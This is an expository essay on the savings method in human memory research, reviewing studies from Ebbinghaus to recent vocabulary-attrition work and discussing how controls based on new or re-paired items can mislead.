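Ebbinghaus noticed that he learned more slowly late in the day. This affected his results for the one-hour and nine-hour intervals, because he learned those series in the morning and relearned them later. To estimate the effect, he compared his times for new series at different hours. Eight series took him an average of 1,112 seconds in the morning and 1,258 in the evening, so in the 1885 book he took about 12% off his evening relearning times. Like a comparison with a new list, this correction judged relearning against the time new material would have taken him at that hour.

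Without the correction, Ebbinghaus's saving after nine hours would be about 26% instead of 36%, and he would seem to have remembered more after a full day, when he saved 34%. But he was uneasy about the correction and said he would need more tests to determine it properly.

At longer intervals, Ebbinghaus controlled for time of day by relearning each series at the same hour he had first learned it. After one day he saved 34% in the morning, 33% around noon and 35% in the evening, even though the evening series took longer to learn. He also kept to the same hour on successive days when he later studied repeated relearning.

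Radossawljewitsch's curve has such a dip. As Murre and Dros recount, his participants saved 47% after eight hours, 69% after one day and 61% after two. In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach took the rise as a sign that sleep helps memory. But Finkenbinder had pointed out in 1913 that the participants had relearned all the eight-hour lists in the afternoon, when they learned more slowly. He suggested correcting the eight-hour figure to 66%, which leaves a rise of only three points between eight hours and one day.

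Dros's savings also rose, from 28% after nine hours to 32% after a day. Murre and Dros think the forgetting curve probably does jump at about 24 hours, and they mention sleep as a possible cause. Time of day is another possible explanation, because a nine-hour interval usually moves relearning to a different part of the day, while a 24-hour interval need not. Heller, Mack and Seitz, who replicated the curve in 1991 with two learners, found no effect of time of day, so the size of the effect may vary from person to person.

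### Slower learning as the experiment went on

The learning times that Murre and Dros reported drifted upward despite practice beforehand. Dros learned the 31-day lists early, and they took him an average of 1,684 seconds, compared with 1,786 to 1,883 seconds for the other intervals.

Measured in seconds, their correction raises his 31-day saving by about five points, from about 9% to about 14%. The uncorrected figure of 4% counts repetitions instead, so comparing it with the 14% makes the correction look larger than it is.

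Spreading each interval's lists over the experiment solves only part of this problem. It makes the first learning times comparable between intervals, but the learner still slows down between learning a list and relearning it, and slows down more over a longer interval. At 2.67 seconds a day, the slowdown is about 16 seconds over six days and 83 over 31. To remove it, the experimenter has to know what a new list would cost at the time of relearning. For Dros's 31-day lists, the trend puts that cost at about 1,684 + 83, or 1,767 seconds. He relearned them in 1,532, so the item-specific saving is:

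(N − R) / N = (1,767 − 1,532) / 1,767 = 13%

This is still well below the 20% to 26% that Ebbinghaus and the two learners in the 1991 study saved after 31 days. Dros learned between 23 and 33 lists in between, but Murre and Dros found almost no relationship between that number and his low scores. He may have forgotten more than the other three learners did.

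## How do new items in the same session isolate memory for the old ones?

Ebbinghaus learned his shuffled series and his unchanged ones on different days, so comparing them assumed that he was in much the same state each day. In 1971 the psychologist Thomas Nelson avoided this problem by having people study old and new items in one list and comparing how many of each kind they got right.

### Nelson's mixed list

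Nelson used pairs of numbers and nouns. As Groninger and Groninger describe his design, it works like this:

1. People learn a list of pairs. The experimenter doesn't mention a later test, so they have little reason to rehearse the pairs at home.
2. They come back several weeks later. The experimenter shows them each number and gives them as long as they like to produce the noun.
3. The experimenter picks out the pairs they missed.
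4. A random half of the missed pairs stay as they were. These are the old pairs.
5. The experimenter shuffles the numbers and nouns of the other half to make new pairs.
6. People study the old and new pairs in one mixed list and take a test. Savings is the percentage of old pairs they get right minus the percentage of new pairs.

Suppose a person misses 44–BOOK, 17–DOCTOR, 96–CHAIR and 95–CAMP. If the experimenter keeps 17–DOCTOR and 95–CAMP, the new pairs are 96–BOOK and 44–CHAIR.

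The test in step 2 matters because people may still remember some of the pairs and would do well on those. Picking the old pairs at random should make them no easier than the others, on average. Re-pairing keeps the words and numbers equally familiar in both kinds of pair, so only the link between 96 and BOOK is new.

Mixing old and new pairs in one list balances practice, warm-up and fatigue more closely than putting the new pairs in a separate list. With separate lists, the learner will be less warmed up, or less tired, for whichever comes first. In a shuffled list, old and new pairs come equally early on average.

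The mixed list also replaces trial counts with percentages. A 50% saving in trials is hard to compare with recalling six words out of ten, but after a fixed amount of study, savings and recall are in the same units.

Even when the pairs are mixed, people may not give each one the same attention. Someone who finds that 17–DOCTOR comes back easily might spend the rest of that pair's study time rehearsing 96–BOOK, which would make the savings look smaller. The design also gives no estimate of the general gain, L − N, because it doesn't compare the new pairs with the person's first learning.

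### Pairs that people could neither recall nor recognize

In 1978 Nelson applied the design to pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognized, and he still found savings. This suggested that relearning could detect traces too weak for a recognition test.

Groninger and Groninger suspected that Nelson's comparison was biased against recognition. People remember better when they get the kind of test they expected while studying. Nelson had used recall tests both to teach the pairs originally and to measure savings, so recognition was the unfamiliar test and might have missed some memories. Groninger and Groninger reversed the bias by training people with recognition tests and measuring savings with recall.

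Thirty-five psychology students took part in both sessions. In the first, they studied 20 number-noun pairs for five seconds each, then chose the right noun for each number from five options. All five options came from the list, so knowing which nouns were on it didn't help. A correct answer didn't count if the student said it was a guess. Once a student had recognized a pair, the experimenter removed it from the list to avoid overlearning. The students then took a reasoning test, which made the memory task look like one part of a larger set of tests.

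The participants returned after two, three or four weeks. The experimenter asked for each noun twice, since people sometimes succeed on a second attempt, but they still missed between 81% and 86% of the pairs. Then they tried to match all 20 numbers to all 20 nouns on a sheet. The sheet didn't show which number went with which noun, whereas a multiple-choice test would have shown each correct pair again and so given the old pairs some extra study.

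The experimenter now sorted each student's pairs into three pools: those the student had recalled, only recognized, or neither recalled nor recognized. About half the pairs in each pool stayed the same, and the experimenter re-paired the rest only within their own pool. If a student still remembered 40–SHIP, for example, SHIP could not go with a number from a forgotten pair, because the memory of 40 might interfere with learning the new pair.

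The students knew that some pairs would be old and some new. They studied the list once, read out numbers for 20 seconds to clear their short-term memory, and took three tests. In the first they had eight seconds to recall each noun, in the second they had unlimited time, and the third was another matching test. There were no meaningful differences between the three intervals, so Groninger and Groninger combined them:

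| Test after one study trial | Neither recalled nor recognized: old | New | Gap | Recognized but not recalled: old | New | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall within 8 seconds | 38.3% | 25.3% | 13.0 | 60.0% | 27.3% | 32.7 |
| Recall with unlimited time | 38.3% | 31.3% | 7.0 | 65.0% | 40.9% | 24.1 |
| Matching | 46.0% | 33.7% | 12.3 | 62.5% | 43.2% | 19.3 |

The 13-point gap comes from 248 old pairs and 249 new ones, about seven of each per student, so it amounts to roughly one extra pair remembered per student. The effect was small but fairly consistent. When Groninger and Groninger calculated a score for each student, the average was significantly above zero on all three tests.

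The unlimited recall test gave the weakest result. The extra time helped the students recall more of the new pairs but no more of the old ones, so the gap shrank to seven points. On the combined data, the gap was barely significant, and only on a one-tailed test. Some of the advantage under the eight-second limit may therefore reflect how quickly the students could recall old pairs rather than how many they had learned.

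The gaps were larger for pairs that students had recognized but not recalled. Groninger and Groninger suggested that these pairs had left stronger traces and that one study trial added the same amount to every trace, so more of the recognized pairs would become strong enough to recall. But this group had only 40 old pairs and 44 new ones, and the difference between 33 points and 13 could plausibly be due to chance.

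The matching test complicates the comparison in two ways. Someone who matches numbers and nouns at random gets one right on average, however many there are. With 35 students, up to about 35 of the 84 "recognized" pairs could have been lucky guesses, so the real traces in this group may have been stronger than they look. But a student who correctly matched 17 with DOCTOR also got a little extra practice on that pair before relearning. Students got no such practice on pairs they matched incorrectly, so the evidence from the wholly forgotten pairs is cleaner, even though the effect is smaller.

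Groninger and Groninger also considered how a trace that doesn't help with recognition could still help with relearning. A student might first have learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849. Weeks later, 49 no longer brings the gold rush to mind, even when MONEY is one of the options on a recognition test. But when the student sees 49 and MONEY together again and tries to connect them, the same idea may come back. On this account, the student has kept the old mnemonic rather than a faint copy of the pair. Either kind of memory would count as item-specific savings, since 49 and a noun from another pair would not bring the gold rush back.

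### New words for old numbers

Nelson and his colleagues also used new items to find out what kind of information survives. They paired the number from a forgotten pair with a new word, either related or unrelated to the forgotten one. If people learn related words more easily than unrelated ones, some of the old word's meaning must have survived.

Nelson's student Colin MacLeod summarized their results in *Bilingual Episodic Memory* (1976). He reported that people who had forgotten 56–CAR found it easier to learn 56–VEHICLE or 56–BUICK than 56 with an unrelated word, but that repeated experiments found no reliable benefit for a synonym such as AUTO, or for antonyms and associated words. This is odd, since AUTO is closer in meaning to CAR than VEHICLE is. Nelson, Fehling and Moore-Glascock published more work of this kind in 1979, and according to a later review, Nelson's studies showed savings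 for the sound of words as well as their meaning.

MacLeod extended the method to two languages. He had 23 students of French learn 20 number-word pairs, half with English words and half with French ones, until they could recall the whole list without a mistake. Five weeks later they did a short practice list to reduce warm-up effects, and then recalled about 36% of the words. The relearning list was entirely in English or entirely in French. Some numbers kept their original word, some were paired with its translation (HORSE for CHEVAL), and the rest were paired with an unrelated word.

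After one study trial, the students recalled 70% of the forgotten words that had stayed the same and 59% of the translations. They recalled 34% of the unrelated words in the original language and 41% of those in the other language. Averaged over languages, keeping the meaning raised recall from 38% to 65%.

A student might see the number with HORSE, remember that the word used to be CHEVAL, and translate. MacLeod checked for this by testing the original words again after relearning. Keeping the meaning helped even with pairs whose original word the student still couldn't produce, although the effect was much smaller. So the students didn't need to recover the old word to benefit from it.

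The translations are useful because neither they nor the unrelated words were on the first list. The student had not seen HORSE in the experiment before, so the word itself can't have become more familiar. But the student might have remembered that there was a horse somewhere on the list, which would make HORSE easier to learn with any number. A stricter control would put HORSE with a number from a different forgotten pair.

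The same problem affects the comparison between identical and unrelated words. The 36-point gap in the original language (70% against 34%) is nearly three times the 13 points that Groninger and Groninger found with re-paired words. Familiarity with the words themselves could account for part of the gap, and re-pairing would have removed that part. But MacLeod's students had also learned the pairs more thoroughly and studied them for eight seconds rather than five, and he didn't exclude pairs they could still recognize. We can't tell how much of the difference between the two results comes from the choice of control.

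In *The Six R's of Remembering*, MacLeod also describes experiments on pictures he published in 1988. He found savings for words, line drawings and photographs, including ones people had failed to recognize before relearning. But the savings appeared only when he tested people by recall after relearning, not by recognition. He took this as a sign that relearning helps people retrieve a memory, not only store it.

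This conflicts with the 12-point gap that Groninger and Groninger found on their second matching test. Matching may demand more retrieval than other kinds of recognition, since checking all 20 nouns for each number is harder than checking a few options. Their students had also just attempted recall twice, which could have helped with the matching. Either way, an experimenter who measures relearning only by recognition might miss savings that a recall test would detect.

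### The same words in a different order

For a sequence, scrambling the order is equivalent to re-pairing, and Ebbinghaus did this with his syllables. Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021), in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, put the original and scrambled orders in one list and tested a 67-year-old memory.

The learner was the psychologist Richard Atkinson, one of the authors. For his doctoral research in 1954, he had tested 84 people on sequences of adjectives such as *angry*, *precise* and *timid*. They had to call out each word before it appeared, and he had to know the sequences thoroughly to score their answers as they spoke. Decades later he wondered whether he had retained any of the sequences.

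Atkinson's colleagues made two lists from the old adjectives, one of 12 words and one of 14. Half of each list kept the original order and the other half was scrambled. Atkinson learned the lists on different days, going through each one 15 times and trying to say the next word. Words near the start of a list were easier, so the half in the original order came first on one day and second on the other. On average he anticipated 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order.

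He didn't know about the two orders. He guessed that only some of the words came from his old lists, when in fact they all did, and he noticed nothing special about any of them. So he probably didn't try harder on the original sequences, a possibility that had worried Ebbinghaus.

Maxcey and colleagues call the result "anecdotal but suggestive". They reported no significance tests because such a small sample could have produced the difference by chance. With one learner and two lists, the difference could arise if the words in the original order were slightly easier to connect with each other. Ebbinghaus could at least repeat his comparison many times.

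They also suggest why the order might have survived when the words no longer seemed familiar. Atkinson must have come across *angry* and *timid* in many other settings since 1954, but rarely one straight after the other. This later experience would have interfered much more with his memory of having studied the individual words than with his memory of their sequence. If so, this kind of control might be especially good at finding old traces of common words, because it tests memory for the sequence, which everyday life disturbs least.

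### Wholly new words

People who learned a language at school and haven't used it since often believe they have lost it. Researchers who study *language attrition*, the loss of a language through disuse, have used the savings method to test whether they have. Re-pairing is awkward here because it would mean teaching people the wrong meanings of real words, so the usual control is a set of words they have never met.

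In the largest of these studies, *Savings in the Relearning of Second Language Vocabulary*, Hansen, Umeda and McKinney (2002) tested 304 English-speaking missionaries who had returned from Japan and Korea. They reported the strongest savings anyone had found for vocabulary. Savings seemed to decline with time, but people who had been away longer also tended to be older, so age could explain some of the decline. Savings were greater among people who still had a larger vocabulary.

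De Bot, Martens and Stoessel (2004) found the same advantage in students learning German in the United States and French in the Netherlands. The students were better at learning words they had probably once known than completely new ones, and they still remembered the old words better on a later test. Isurin and Seidel (2015), in *Traces of Memory for a Lost Childhood Language*, applied the comparison to adoption, where earlier searches for traces of a child's first language had given conflicting results.

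Geary (2024), in *Second language attrition and the Savings Paradigm*, describes one such experiment in unusual detail. Her participants were four adults who had learned Irish at school, moved to Germany, and barely used the language for about 30 years. She first tested them on 200 Irish words, most of them from a book they all had to read for their final exams. One man knew so many that she had to test him on 69 less common words as well to find enough he had forgotten.

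Two weeks later the participants studied 25 to 50 words that they had neither recalled nor recognized. Geary mixed in 26 invented words and didn't tell them that any were invented. Each word, real or invented, appeared with an English translation for eight seconds. About an hour later, the participants could produce 49% to 68% of the real words but only 0% to 15% of the invented ones. After another month without study, they could produce 10% to 44% of the real words and 0% to 4% of the invented ones.

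Inventing the words guarantees that nobody has learned them before, which is hard to ensure with real words in a language someone studied for years. But the gap of 45 to 60 points in the first test probably includes much besides memory for particular words. A person who has forgotten *bádóir* (boatman) but still knows *bád* (boat) has much less to learn than someone starting from nothing. Real Irish words may also look and sound more familiar to someone who went to school in Ireland. These advantages come from knowing Irish and would also help with real Irish words the person had never seen.

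We also don't know whether the invented words were as easy to learn as the real ones. Two of the four people recalled none of them, so the comparison shows only that they were hard to learn in the time available. They were still hard a year later, when Geary had everyone study the whole list again. The invented words were no longer new by then, but the four people recalled a total of only seven out of a possible 104, compared with five the first time.

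de Bot and Stoessel (2000), in *In Search of Yesterday's Words*, had a different worry. They tested two Germans who had learned Dutch as children and hadn't used it for 30 years. They found traces of Dutch vocabulary, even for words that don't resemble German ones, but warned that real memory can be difficult to tell apart from good learning strategies. Relearning some of the words did not seem to bring back the rest of the set.

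The new words should help with this problem, since someone with good learning strategies can use them on both old and new words. The man who did best in Geary's study learned more of the invented words than anyone else, which could reflect his experience as a language teacher, though he had also seen those words once before, in his extra test. He still recalled 68% of the real words and 15% of the invented ones, so general skill at learning words can't explain most of the difference. It could explain some of it if his strategies worked better on words that resembled Irish he knew.

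Geary criticizes the two earlier studies, by de Bot and Stoessel and by Hansen and colleagues, for giving people very few words to relearn. People can more easily learn everything on a short list from scratch, which makes it hard to tell whether they are reviving old words or learning them anew. This is a reason to use a longer list, but it doesn't undermine the savings the studies found. If people can learn the whole list, they will also do well on the new words, and the advantage of the old ones will shrink.

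In vocabulary studies, researchers are also less sure what people once knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter watches people learn every pair. Geary knew that all four had read the book, but not that each of them had learned every word in it. Any word that someone had never learned would still count as old, even though it had left no memory trace, so the measured savings would be too small.

### The same words for people who never learned them

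An experimenter can also give the same items to different learners. For example, people who have never studied Irish could learn Geary's list of real Irish words and invented ones. If they also learned the real words much more easily, part of the gap would come from the words themselves rather than from memory.

This solves the problem of item difficulty but loses the main benefit of the mixed list, where the same person learns all the items in the same state. First-time learners may differ in ability, and they lack practice with the task and knowledge of the language. A better comparison group would be people who studied Irish for as long but read different books at school, because they would know the language equally well without having met these particular words.

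In a laboratory, experimenters can keep both advantages by teaching list A to half the participants and list B to the other half, then later having everyone study A and B mixed together. Each item is then old for half the participants and new for the rest.

| Comparison with the old items | What is the same for both | What the advantage of the old items can include |
|---|---|---|
| Re-paired cues and targets | Learner, session, familiarity of the words | Memory for the links |
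| Same words in a scrambled order | Learner, session, familiarity of the words | Memory for neighbours or positions |
| Wholly new items | Learner, session | Memory for links and words, knowledge of related material, easier items |
| Unrelated new words for old cues | Learner, session, familiarity of the cues | Memory for links and for the old words |
| Same items, first-time learners | The items themselves | Any memory for the items, plus differences in practice, knowledge and ability |

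The experimenter compares a related new word, such as VEHICLE, with an unrelated new word. Because neither is an old item, the difference between them estimates how much of the old meaning survived, but not whether the exact word did.

An experimenter who wants to know about both links and words can put two kinds of new pair in one list. Suppose that after one study trial people recall 40% of the old pairs, 25% of the re-paired ones and 18% of pairs made from wholly new numbers and nouns. The advantage of 22 points then divides as follows:

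old − wholly new = (old − re-paired) + (re-paired − wholly new)

22 = 15 + 7

The 15 points estimate memory for the links, and the 7 points estimate the benefit of familiar numbers and nouns. Both estimates assume that old links don't hinder new ones, an assumption also in doubt for Ebbinghaus's random order. If interference lowered the re-paired score from 30% to 25%, the links actually account for 10 points and familiarity for 12.

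## When does the new-item control itself mislead?

### Interference from the old pairs

If having once learned 96–CHAIR makes 96–BOOK harder to learn, this negative transfer will make savings look larger than they are.

Greeno, James and Dapolito (1971), in *A Cognitive Interpretation of Negative Transfer and Forgetting of Paired Associates*, estimated how much re-pairing old items can slow learning. They analysed experiments in which people learned one list of pairs and then a second, made of either wholly new items or the old cues and responses re-paired. They assumed that a learner first stores a pair and then learns to retrieve it reliably from its cue, and they used a probability model to estimate how many trials each stage took. The two stages together took 2.7 trials for wholly new pairs and 3.8 for re-paired ones in one experiment, and 3.6 and 7.3 in another.

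Someone who relearned old pairs exactly as fast as wholly new ones would seem to have savings of 29% in the first experiment and 51% in the second if the re-paired lists were the control. These figures are probably near the high end, because people in these experiments went straight from one list to the next, whereas in a savings experiment the old pairs have had weeks to fade.

Using only pairs that the person has failed to recall, as Nelson did, reduces the problem further, because a word that doesn't come to mind competes less. But Greeno and colleagues argued that people tend to think of a cue or response as they did when they first studied it, even when they can't recall the pair. They called this *persistent encoding*. Someone who once thought of 49 as the year of the gold rush may do so again, which doesn't help them learn 49–CHAIR. Greeno and colleagues proposed this for lists learned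 in quick succession, so applying it to lists learned weeks apart is more speculative.

Forgotten answers can also come back. For the relearning phase, MacLeod paired the numbers of some forgotten words with unrelated words. When he retested his students of French afterward, they recalled between 14% and 19% of those forgotten words in the right language. Some of these may have competed with the new words during relearning, though a second attempt at recall often brings back a few words anyway.

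Another of his results suggests that the interference was modest. Students learned about 41% of the unrelated words when they still remembered the number's old word, and 38% when they had forgotten it. If old pairs seriously obstructed new ones, students should have learned fewer unrelated words when they remembered the old pair. But they may have remembered certain pairs because the numbers were easy to work with, which would have hidden some of the interference.

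Practice can also hide interference from the original pairs. Kyllonen and Tirre (1989), in *Individual Differences in Associative Learning and Forgetting*, taught 710 US Air Force recruits 13 name–number pairs such as Jones–13. Most of the recruits then learned the same names and numbers re-paired. To get each pair right once, they needed about 70 tries for the original list and 51 for the re-paired one. To get each pair right three times in a row, they needed about 172 and 155. Practice and familiarity evidently outweighed any interference, but without a wholly new list we can't tell how much interference there was.

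The recruits' results also show why an experimenter shouldn't re-pair the parts of pairs that the person will later relearn. Recruits who learned the re-paired list recalled between 27% and 36% of the original pairs on their first attempt, while those who took a break instead recalled 53%. Such interference makes savings look too small. Nelson's design avoids it because the new pairs use numbers and words from old pairs other than the ones being relearned.

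Negative transfer suggests that the person retained something, since studying 96–CHAIR could not make 96–BOOK harder to learn if they had retained nothing from it. In one early experiment, people learned more slowly after the experimenter re-paired the parts of pairs they had failed. The experimenter took this as evidence of associations too weak to produce a correct answer. Negative transfer therefore casts more doubt on the size of a saving than on its existence.

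Wholly new items avoid the interference, but learners also score lower on them because they haven't met the parts before. Both controls therefore tend to exaggerate memory for the link. If an experimenter uses both, the smaller gap is probably closer to the truth, though it may still be too large.

A compromise is to give old words new numbers. Greeno and colleagues made seven comparisons between this arrangement and full re-pairing. Learning to retrieve the pairs was significantly easier with new cues in all seven, while the ease of storing them differed significantly in only one. A pair such as 26–BOOK, where 26 wasn't on the first list, would keep the word familiar and remove most of the interference from the cue. The number would be less familiar, but that probably matters less for a two-digit number than for a nonsense syllable.

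### Fast learners and hard pairs

Kyllonen and Tirre mainly asked whether people who learn quickly also remember better. The recruits studied each pair until they got it right once, twice in a row or three times in a row, depending on their group. After the re-paired list or the break, they tried to recall the original pairs and then relearned them.

Fast learners remembered more and relearned faster, even though they had studied the pairs fewer times. After Kyllonen and Tirre controlled for training conditions, two measures of initial learning speed explained an additional 32% of the variation in relearning and 23% in recall.

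But a recruit might have learned the original list quickly because the pairs happened to suit him. If he had a friend called Jones who was born on the 13th, that would help him both learn and relearn the list. So Kyllonen and Tirre also measured general learning speed with three tests that used other material, including a long list of words to recall in any order. General speed explained a smaller but still significant share, about 6% of the variation in relearning and 4% in recall.

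Slow learners also had more tries at other pairs between finishing a pair and reaching the next test, which gave them more chance to forget it. When Kyllonen and Tirre allowed for this, general speed no longer added significantly to the prediction. They argued that the adjustment was unfair because slow learning caused the extra tries, but accepted that it complicated their interpretation.

Differences in learning ability matter most when one group relearns old items and another learns new ones, because if the relearning group happens to learn faster, its advantage will look like savings. A mixed list, in which each person learns both old and new items, removes most of this bias.

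The forgotten pairs can still be harder than the new ones, because a retention test tends to pick out the harder pairs as forgotten. In an invented example, a list contains ten easy pairs and ten hard ones, and a month later the learner has forgotten only the hard ones. The new pairs, prepared in advance, are also half easy and half hard. After one study trial, the learner recalls 50% of the easy new pairs and 20% of the hard ones, an average of 35%. The learner also recalls 35% of the old hard pairs after one trial, because some memory of them survived. There seem to be no savings, but recall of the old hard pairs is 15 points higher than recall of equally hard new pairs.

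Dividing the failed pairs at random *after* the retention test deals with this, because the old and new pairs then come from the same hard set. It also matters to divide each person's pairs separately. In MacLeod's experiment, students who had learned the list faster remembered more of it five weeks later (trials and recall correlated at −0.64), so slow learners supplied more of the failed pairs. If the experimenter splits each person's failed pairs in half, slow learners will supply as many old pairs as new ones.

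Random assignment can't make the links equally hard, though. A person may fail 96–CHAIR because nothing about 96 suggests a chair, and re-pairing puts both the number and the word into new pairs that may be easier to link. The old pairs keep the links that proved difficult, while the new pairs have a mix of easy and hard ones. This should make savings look slightly too small. One partial remedy is to use new pairs that other people have learned and then failed after the same delay.

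Comparing the savings of fast and slow learners is also difficult because the two groups must first have learned the material equally well, and the result depends on how the experimenter defines that. As Kyllonen and Tirre recount, the psychologist Benton Underwood found in 1954 that slow learners needed 19 correct answers to a pair before they were as likely to get it right on the next trial as fast learners were after nine. When he matched the groups on that likelihood, they recalled equally well a day later. Kyllonen and Tirre instead matched their recruits on correct answers in a row, and the fast learners remembered more. They pointed out that some forgetting happens even in the minute or so between trials, so Underwood's method may have removed part of the difference he was looking for.

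### Learning from the retention test

The test that identifies the failed pairs may also affect how well people study them afterwards. Trying to retrieve material can improve later study, an effect called *test-potentiated learning*. If trying to recall the word for 17 makes 17–DOCTOR easier to relearn, the savings will look too large, because the re-paired 96–BOOK gets no matching benefit when people haven't tried to recall BOOK from 96. If the test improves all later study equally, both kinds of pair benefit and the subtraction removes the effect.

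*When is test-potentiated learning item-specific versus generalized?* (Bolte, 2019) compared these possibilities using weakly related English word pairs. Testing had no effect with a retention interval of less than a minute, but with a 24-hour interval it helped tested pairs more than untested pairs, including ones that people studied only after the test. So at least part of the benefit was specific to the pairs people had tried to recall. Cho, Neely and colleagues had earlier found no pair-specific benefit with Swahili–English pairs.

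Number–noun pairs could behave like either. Groninger and Groninger began testing within about half a minute of the end of relearning, as did MacLeod. That delay is closer to the interval at which Bolte found no effect. An experimenter who waits a day or more before the final test has more reason to worry that the new-item control is misleading.

There is good evidence that tests also help people learn other material. Yang, Potts and Shanks (2018) review this *forward testing effect* in *Enhancing learning and retrieval of new information*. *The Effects of Interspersed Retrieval Practice in Multiple-List Learning* describes the standard experiment, by Szpunar and colleagues. Three groups study five lists of words. After each of the first four lists, one group does arithmetic, one studies the list again and one tries to recall it. The experimenter then compares how well the groups recall the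 fifth list.

Pastötter, Urban and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Practice Enhances New Learning but does Not Affect Performance*, had people either recall or restudy two lists before learning a third. Recalling the earlier lists helped them learn the third but didn't improve their arithmetic. The benefit may also depend on the kind of retrieval. *A Special Issue Introduction* describes an experiment in which people watched two 15-minute lecture videos and learned more from the second if they had just recalled the content of the first. Recalling events from their own lives, or generating words from general knowledge, didn't help.

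In a mixed list, the forward effect should help the old and new pairs about equally. It becomes a problem if the new items go to a separate group that hasn't taken a retention test. The relearning group will then have an advantage that doesn't come from remembering the old items, and its savings will look too large. Testing the new-item group on an unrelated list they had learned earlier would make the comparison fairer.

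Wrong answers on the test can cause the opposite error. A student who wrongly matches 44 with CHAIR might then get 44–CHAIR as a "new" pair and have a head start on it. Groninger and Groninger checked for this and found it in only 1.7% of items, which students recalled no better than other new pairs.

An experimenter could measure the effect of the test directly by leaving a random half of the old pairs out of it. If the learner remembered the tested pairs better after relearning, part of the apparent savings could come from the test. But the experimenter would not know which of the untested pairs the learner had forgotten, and so would have to compare all the tested pairs with all the untested ones. The difference would include the benefit of having successfully recalled some of the tested pairs.

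### Noticing old pairs and reviving old mnemonics

Learners who notice the old pairs may neglect them in favour of the new ones. But they may instead find the old pairs interesting and work harder on them, which would make savings look too large.

The experimenter can avoid mentioning that some items are old and ask people afterwards which old ones they noticed, but their reports may not be very accurate. When MacLeod retested the original words, he required his students to answer every item and to judge whether each answer had the right meaning and the right language. They judged 38% of the answers that were wrong on both counts to be right on both.

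Noticing might be one of the causes of savings. In a later article, MacLeod discussed *reminding*, in which an event brings back an earlier, related one. He and his colleagues had people produce words from definitions, repeating some of the words. Repetition greatly improved recall but had a smaller effect on recognition. They proposed that the second occasion reminds people of the first and so leaves an additional memory. MacLeod strongly suspected that people must consciously recognize the repetition to benefit.

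If he is right, a person who relearns 17–DOCTOR may do well partly because they remember having seen it before. That would fit his finding of savings on recall tests but not on recognition tests. Atkinson's results are weak evidence that conscious reminding isn't the whole explanation, since Atkinson noticed nothing familiar about his old sequences.

Groninger and Groninger's account of the gold rush also depends on relearning bringing back the conditions in which the student first thought of the idea. They cited evidence from Smith that people recall more when they imagine themselves back where they learned the material. They reasoned that 49 alone may suggest many things before the gold rush, and that the wrong options on a recognition test discourage a long search.

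A revived mnemonic counts as a surviving trace only if the student stored the idea in the first session and seeing the pair brings it back. If the student has no memory of the idea and thinks of it again, they are using their knowledge of history, as they would with a new pair.

Random pairing gives some protection against mistaking a reinvented mnemonic for a remembered one. A re-paired number and word are as likely to suggest a good mnemonic as an original pair was. The failed pairs probably had worse mnemonics than most, since good ones would have aided recall. So if old pairs do reliably better than re-paired ones, reinvention is unlikely to be the reason.

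An experimenter could test this by asking people to report their mnemonics in both sessions. If old pairs kept an advantage even when the learner used a different mnemonic the second time, a revived idea would be less likely to explain it. MacLeod's retest gives a rough parallel, with the old word in place of a mnemonic. Keeping the meaning explained 34% of the variation in relearning when the old word came back, and 6% when it didn't. But the 34% is hard to interpret, because some of those words were in the relearning list and the students may just have learned them again.

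A revived mnemonic can also widen the gap by both raising the score for old pairs and lowering the score for re-paired ones. Thinking of the gold rush, for example, might help with 49–MONEY but interfere with other pairs that contain 49. If the score for old pairs rose from 30% to 38% and the score for re-paired ones fell from 30% to 25%, the gap would be 13 points, although the mnemonic raised the old pairs' score by only eight.

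### How the measure changes the saving

Even with well-matched items, the size of a saving depends on how the experimenter measures it. Suppose that a learner studies a mixed list four times, with a test after each study trial:

| Study trial | Old pairs recalled | New pairs recalled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
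| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gap disappears by the fourth trial because scores on the old pairs have no room left to improve. This *ceiling effect* makes savings look too small. A list that is too hard causes a similar problem, because a learner who scores zero may have nearly learned the pairs or not begun to learn them.

Counting trials gives different answers from the same results. If the learner must reach 40%, the old pairs take one trial and the new ones take two, a saving of 50%. If the target is 70%, the old pairs take two trials and the new ones take three, a saving of 33%. If it is 100%, both take four and the saving is zero. Some of this variation comes from counting only whole trials.

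The saving can also change when it is measured in time instead of trials. Suppose people answer old pairs more quickly, so that each trial takes 60 seconds for the old pairs and 80 for the new ones. If reaching 70% takes two trials for the old pairs and three for the new, it takes 120 seconds and 240 seconds, a saving of 33% in trials but 50% in time.

The choice of target wouldn't matter if memory strength grew in proportion to study time. Murre and Chessa assume it does, but their evidence comes from one highly practiced learner, Ebbinghaus. Nelson had objected that without proportional growth, we can't meaningfully compare savings of different sizes.

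Murre and Chessa also mention Nelson's objection that savings scores are unreliable when people have to get the whole list right once or twice. One hard-to-learn item can add several trials. Stopping at 50% or 80% correct reduces this problem and keeps the scores away from the ceiling.

Averaging trials across people raises a similar issue. A drop from 200 trials to 100 adds ten times as much to the average saving in trials as a drop from 20 to 10, though each is a saving of 50%. In Kyllonen and Tirre's study, a few recruits needed so many trials to relearn the list that the researchers analysed the logarithms of the trial counts, which treat equal percentage changes as equal. Even then, the recall and relearning measures didn't agree completely. The number of pairs a recruit got right on the first pass through the original list helped predict later recall, but it added nothing to the prediction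 of relearning trials once the researchers had controlled for the original learning trials.

In the invented example, the old pairs are never behind, so the evidence that something survived doesn't depend on the unit. Claims about *how much* survived are less secure. Groninger and Groninger found a gap of 33 points for pairs that students had recognized and 13 for pairs they had not, but we can't conclude that the recognized pairs had left two and a half times as much memory. Reporting the whole learning curve, and choosing the main measure before seeing the results, at least lets readers check whether such a comparison holds with a different target or unit.

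## Do relearned skills show the same split?

Besides testing Atkinson on his old adjectives, Maxcey and colleagues tested another co-author, the psychologist Denis Cousineau, on a skill he had last practised 22 years earlier. He relearned it with the old materials and then learned it with new ones.

### A visual search after 22 years

In 1998 and 1999, Cousineau spent 74 one-hour sessions searching for shapes on a screen. The shapes were circles with four spokes, unlike anything he would meet in daily life. Four were always targets and four were always distractors. Each display showed one, two or four shapes, and half the displays contained a target.

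After 22 years he did 15 sessions with the same shapes, followed by 15 with new shapes of the same type. He made few errors at any stage, so Maxcey and colleagues looked at his speed. With the old shapes, he started at about the speed he had reached in the 12th search session of his original training, and he soon approached his final speed. With the new shapes he had to learn to search again, but he still did better than when he first learned the task. Maxcey and colleagues thought this general benefit probably came from learning to learn.

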